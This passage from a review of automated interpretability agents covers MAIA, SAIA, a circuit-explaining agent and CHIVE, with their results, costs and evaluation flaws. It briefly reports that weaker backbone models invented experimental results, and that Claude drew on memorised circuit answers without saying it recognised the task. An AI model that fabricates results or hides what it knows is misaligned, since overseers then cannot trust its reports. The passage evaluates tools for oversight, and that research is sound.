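In another experiment, the researchers gave MAIA access to ResNet-152's output for a whole class, such as "labrador retriever", instead of a single neuron. They asked it to find settings in which the score was low even though the right object was in the picture. In MIT CSAIL's example, MAIA found that the model was likely to misclassify black labradors, suggesting a bias towards dogs with yellow fur. MAIA found uniform scores for some other classes, including "flagpole". This is mildly reassuring, because the prompt's instruction to reveal biases could have led MAIA to invent one.

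Rott Shaham and colleagues describe this search as exploratory and say it found only broad categories of failure. They give examples rather than a success rate, so it isn't clear how often MAIA misses a real bias or reports a false one. Image generation could cause false alarms. For example, the classifier may give black labradors low scores because Stable Diffusion draws them badly. Testing the classifier on real photographs would show whether this is the case. The researchers also warn that finding no bias doesn't show that a model is free of it.

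### Would better tools fix the failures?

Rott Shaham and colleagues suggest that MAIA may be limited more by the quality of its tools than by its ability to use them, and that it will improve as the tools do. To test this, they varied MAIA's source of images and repeated the prediction test on the neurons that experts had described.

| Images available to the agent | ResNet-152 | DINO | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
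| ImageNet exemplars only | 3.53 | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| Generated with Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 3.56 | 1.98 | 3.62 |
| Generated with DALL-E 3 | 4.64 | 1.88 | 4.34 |

DALL-E 3 raised the scores substantially on ResNet-152 and CLIP, to above the experts' averages of 4.15 and 3.29, but lowered the score slightly on DINO. Images generated with Stable Diffusion helped on DINO and CLIP but made almost no difference on ResNet-152. The researchers found that MAIA did best when it started with exemplars and then tested its ideas on generated images, much as the FIND agents did best with both exemplars and experiments.

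The DALL-E 3 result may be inflated because DALL-E 3 also drew the test pictures. An agent that experiments with DALL-E 3's images may settle on wording that suits how DALL-E 3 draws, and would then score higher without understanding the neuron any better. Real photographs, or pictures from a third generator, would be a fairer test. Better image tools probably help, since a failed edit can mislead the agent, but this experiment can't measure how much.

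A better image generator also wouldn't stop the agent from drawing a conclusion from one underwater picture, which is a failure of reasoning. Rott Shaham and colleagues write that full automation will need agents that reason better as well as better tools. They also saw weaker backbone models invent experimental results, as the Llama-2 agents had done on FIND.

Other researchers ran into similar trouble. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) re-ran MAIA with GPT-4o, a newer model than GPT-4V. On the first attempt, MAIA produced no description for about 10 neurons in a ResNet and 20 in a vision transformer. The paper also tested three open models with 7 to 19 billion parameters. These failed to write code that would run, lost track of the images when the prompt was long, and accepted only one image at a time.

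People have since adapted the agent to open models anyway. *LINE* (2026) cites OpenMAIA, a 2025 version built on open models, and *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a shortened MAIA prompt for small models that run locally. That prompt asks for only one to three images or edits per experiment, and the agent has to reach a conclusion after 25 rounds. The MIT group has worked on the reasoning problem more directly. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) added a step in which the agent tests its conclusion on new images and starts again if the conclusion fails.

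## Does automation make interpretability scale?

MIT CSAIL pointed out when it announced MAIA that models can contain millions of neurons, and presented the agent as a way to combine a human experimenter's flexibility with the scale of automated methods. Schwettmann added that one agent could answer many types of question, and hoped tools for understanding AI would keep pace as AI systems grow. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who didn't work on MAIA, thought scaling up such methods might be one of the most important ways to oversee AI safely.

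The claim that automation makes interpretability scale could mean that agents explain more components per hour of human work, that they answer more kinds of questions, or that they work on larger models. The evidence for each is quite different.

### What does an explanation cost?

MAIA's main experiment covered only 300 neurons. No published work appears to have used such an agent to describe every neuron in a model. OpenAI described all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, but with a one-pass method.

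The group's clearest cost figures are for SAIA (Self-reflective Automated Interpretability Agent), the 2025 agent that tests its own conclusions. According to Li and colleagues, a run that uses the maximum of ten rounds costs about $3, and each round takes 10 to 20 minutes on a single graphics card. Most runs stop after two to four rounds. If cost is proportional to the number of rounds, a three-round run would cost about 90 cents and take 30 to 60 minutes.

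SAIA studies whole image classifiers, so its costs are only a rough guide to the cost of explaining neurons. At that rate, explaining as many neurons as GPT-2 has would cost about $276,000 and take 18 to 35 years on one card. A large company could pay for this and run many cards at once, but GPT-2 is small by current standards.

Other researchers have limited the cost by selecting which concepts to explain before running MAIA. *AnyBottle* builds classifiers that make decisions using a small set of named concepts. For images, it starts with 8,192 candidate concepts and statistically selects the ones a task needs, which ranged from 34 for a simple set of photographs to 447 for pictures of skin lesions. An open version of MAIA, running on a model with 8 billion parameters, then names only the selected concepts. AnyBottle's developers consider MAIA impractical for thousands of concepts but practical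 for a few.

This is a sensible use of an expensive tool. It works less well for a safety audit, because the cheap procedure may have left out the important component.

Someone also has to check the names. MAIA called one concept "gas-station fuel nozzle / car fuel-filler inlet", but several of the pictures that activated it more plausibly showed a chainsaw handle. The AnyBottle team found this by looking at the pictures, and recommends that a person review every set of names. That is manageable for a few dozen concepts. For larger numbers, *Understanding AI from the Inside* suggests that experts review a random sample, such as 5%, which would still mean more than 15,000 reviews for 307,200 explanations. The survey also warns that a model can repeat the same error across everything it explains, and that people may trust its reports because they look rigorous.

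Agents probably do save human work, but nobody in this line of research seems to have measured how much is left after the checking.

### An agent that tests its own conclusions

SAIA, which Li and colleagues released in October 2025, automates part of the checking. It looks for attributes that a vision model relies on to recognise an object. For example, a classifier may give a vase a higher score if it holds flowers.

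The agent begins with a loop like MAIA's, generating and editing images until it reaches a conclusion. A separate language model then writes 20 image prompts from that conclusion. All 20 include the object, and 10 also include the attribute. An image generator produces the images, and the vision model scores them. If the two groups' average scores are far enough apart, the run ends.

Otherwise, the agent receives the 20 pictures with their scores, plus the ten highest-scoring real photographs, and starts another round of experiments. The prompt attributes the failed hypothesis to "a fellow scientist", which might make the agent more willing to drop it. In one run, the agent first concluded that a classifier favoured teddy bears in educational settings. In the test, pictures of children interacting with the bears scored highest, so the agent changed its hypothesis. If no hypothesis passes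 within ten rounds, SAIA returns the one that best matched the model's behaviour.

To test the agent, Li and colleagues built 130 object detectors whose scores were designed to depend on an attribute as well as the object. The 18 kinds of dependence include colour, material, setting and the age or gender of a person in the picture. Each detector combines two existing models, one that finds the object and one that checks for the attribute, and lowers its score if the attribute is missing. A bird detector might give its full score only to birds on a beach. Some detectors reverse a familiar association, for example by scoring aprons higher when men wear them.

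The main measure, predictiveness, also uses ten pictures that should score high and ten that should score low. It is the share of the 20 for which the description correctly predicts a high or low score. SAIA's average rose over successive rounds and finished above all three baselines: a one-pass method modelled on MILAN, a MAIA-style agent with the same tools and backbone, and the best of ten independent runs of that agent. SAIA did worse on the reversed associations, probably because its backbone is biased toward the familiar ones.

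Predictiveness favors SAIA because it is almost the same test as SAIA's self-check. SAIA keeps working until its conclusion passes on one set of 20 pictures, and then the researchers grade it on another 20. The baseline with ten runs partly addresses this. The researchers chose its best run by predictiveness, so it also benefited from repeated attempts at the same measure. SAIA still beat it, but this doesn't show that SAIA's descriptions are closer to the truth.

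In a second test, GPT-4 compared two descriptions with the planted dependence and chose the better match. When the dependence was strong, it chose SAIA's description over those from the baselines in 59% to 62% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. This supports the claim that self-checking helps, but the advantage is modest. Because GPT-4 had to choose even when the descriptions were equally good, SAIA may have been slightly better on most detectors or much better on a few.

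The difference between the agents was clearer on ten further detectors, each with two planted attributes. Five responded only to objects with both attributes, such as a bench that was wooden and on a beach. The other five responded to objects with either one, such as a bench that was wooden or on a beach. SAIA identified both attributes in four of the first five detectors and one of the second five. The MAIA-style agent did not identify both in any of the ten.

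The second result matters more for neurons, because a neuron that responds to either dog faces or cupcakes works in the same way. The self-check is poorly suited to this problem. Once the agent has found "dog faces", pictures with dogs will score high and most others will score low, so the conclusion can pass without mentioning cupcakes. Li and colleagues also suspect that the agent stops once it has found one attribute.

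SAIA handled faulty tools better. The researchers replaced half of its image prompts with blank ones, which produced unrelated pictures. In 80% of the corrupted trials, the agent detected the problem and either changed its approach or ignored the bad images. This is encouraging because failed edits sometimes misled MAIA.

### What SAIA found in CLIP and YOLOv8

Li and colleagues then ran SAIA on two widely used models. It concluded that CLIP recognises teachers partly by their classrooms, and that a version of YOLOv8 trained for autonomous driving detects pedestrians more readily at crosswalks. The researchers checked these findings on real photographs with and without the classroom or crosswalk.

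| Model and object | Attribute | Generated images, with / without | Real photographs, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | Classroom | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | Traditional laboratory | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| YOLOv8, biker | Angled or rear view | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | Crosswalk | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

Every difference is in the predicted direction. The crosswalk effect is twice as large in real photographs as in generated ones, while the classroom effect shrinks from 0.05 to 0.02. The effect in a fifth finding, about wine glasses in CLIP, shrinks from 0.06 to 0.01. The two models use different scales, so their differences aren't comparable.

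The crosswalk result is the most important of these, since a car also has to detect people who cross elsewhere. It isn't conclusive, because real photographs with and without crosswalks can differ in other ways too. For example, people at crosswalks may be closer to the camera or less hidden by parked cars. Editing the crosswalk out of the same photographs would be a better test.

### Can an agent explain a circuit?

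There is good evidence that agents can handle more kinds of questions. MAIA described neurons, cleaned up a dog classifier and looked for biases using much the same tools with different prompts. But people still had to set up each task. SAIA's prompt lists several types of bias to look for and gives two sample answers, a preference for white dogs and a preference for surfboards at the beach. Both resemble dependencies that the researchers planted.

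A more ambitious project moved from vision models to circuits in language models. A circuit is a set of model components that together carry out a particular task. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), including Rott Shaham, Andreas and Torralba, gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 six circuits that other researchers had already analysed.

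One circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Most of its components are attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones. The agent received a list of the components and had to work out what each one did. It could see which words a head attended to and the model's provisional prediction for the next word at each layer. It could also replace a component's output with the value from a different sentence and measure the effect on the answer, which MAIA had no tool to do.

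The agent averaged 14.2 tool calls per component. Claude then grouped components that seemed to do the same job, and GPT-5 matched the explanations to the experts' published ones. The agent's explanations often agreed with the experts', but no more consistently than those from a one-pass baseline, in which Claude wrote explanations from a fixed set of experimental results without running any experiments.

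Autonomy required more resources but did not improve the answers by this measure. Haklay and colleagues argue that the measure is unreliable, and their reasons apply to any agent that researchers grade against published work.

One reason is that the experts' answers are open to dispute. Earlier researchers had labelled one attention head in the model Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the word or word fragment just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent graded against the experts' answers could therefore lose marks for being more careful than they were.

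Comparing final answers also leaves out how the agent reached them. The agent tested its ideas on new kinds of sentence, such as one about a company and a client instead of two people, which the one-pass baseline couldn't do. Haklay and colleagues consider this a key advantage. The advantage would be more convincing if the extra experiments led to explanations that made better predictions on new sentences, but their comparison with experts didn't test this.

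Third, Claude already knew some of the answers. When the researchers asked about the "Mary and John" circuit without giving it any experimental results, it listed the components and their roles. During the analysis, it never mentioned recognising the task, and its explanations mostly avoided the published terminology, so the researchers could easily have missed that it knew the circuit. GPT-5, the judge, recalled it too. Claude could also guess plausible roles for components in some of the other circuits.

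To test how much memory mattered, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the experimental results for this circuit. They replaced each result with (1 − *α*) × the original + *α* × a shuffled version, so *α* = 0 left it intact and *α* = 1 made it meaningless. Both the agent and the one-pass baseline did much worse once *α* passed 0.7, whereas the noise should have made little difference if Claude were only reciting the published answer.

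This is evidence that Claude didn't rely on memory alone, but it may still have remembered the list of possible roles and used the results to decide which head had which role. Noise would disrupt that too. A better test would use circuits that were unpublished when the model was trained.

### Grading without an answer key

Haklay and colleagues also propose a test that needs no expert answers. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. They swap the weights that control where each head looks (KQ) separately from those that control what it passes on (OV), and define the distance between heads *h*₁ and *h*₂ as

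*d*(*h*₁, *h*₂) = ½(√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much each swap changes the model's probabilities for the next word. The researchers then calculate a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when heads are close to others in their own group and far from those in other groups. The table gives average scores for the five circuits they tested this way.

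| Circuit | Random groups | Experts | Agent | One-pass baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary and John", GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| "Mary and John", Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The agent and the baseline both beat random grouping on every circuit. The agent does better than the baseline on two circuits and worse on three, mostly by small amounts. So this evaluation, which doesn't use the experts' answers as a standard, also shows no clear benefit from autonomy.

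The swap test has limits too. On four of the circuits, groupings that scored well also tended to agree with the experts', but on Pythia-160M there was almost no relationship between score and agreement. The test also doesn't score the wording of the explanations, so an agent could group the heads correctly, describe every group wrongly and still get a high score. Haklay and colleagues call it a proof of concept.

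### Do the methods reach larger models?

The largest model in the circuit study was LLaMA-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. The agent explained 64 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, and the researchers told it which 64 to study. The vision models that MAIA and SAIA examined were much smaller. The MIT group's own experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether its agents can explain the internals of today's largest models.

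Model size is less of an obstacle when an agent treats the whole model as a black box, because the agent doesn't have to examine each component. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used this approach on language models with up to 397 billion parameters. Their system, CHIVE, looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses, then edits the prompt to find the cause.

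In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong output range for a function called `randomNum(max, min)` in 26 of 30 responses. The parameter names were apparently the cause, since the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses after the agent renamed them to `a` and `b`. An investigation like this takes 5 to 15 experiments and costs roughly $1 to $2 with Claude Opus, or less than a tenth of that with a cheaper model. The system has produced thousands of explanations, though Karvonen and colleagues expect many to be partly wrong or incomplete.

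They also tested whether reading a model's activations helps predict its behaviour. An agent read a conversation and predicted whether a particular edit to the prompt would change what the model did. It could use one of three tools: a model that answers questions about the activations, a model that describes them in words, or a sparse autoencoder, which breaks them down into labelled features. None of the tools improved on predictions from the conversation alone. This held for both models in the main test and for predictors from three companies.

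The result was surprising because similar tools had helped agents find behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. In ordinary conversations, the tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely the connection between them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the word descriptions explicitly stated the cause only 0.6% of the time.

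Karvonen and colleagues didn't let the agent change prompts or activations, because it could then have measured the answer instead of predicting it. Their result therefore isn't evidence against agents that run experiments, such as MAIA, or against the circuit agent's method of swapping in values from another sentence. But it suggests that giving an agent more ways to read a model's activations won't by itself produce better explanations.
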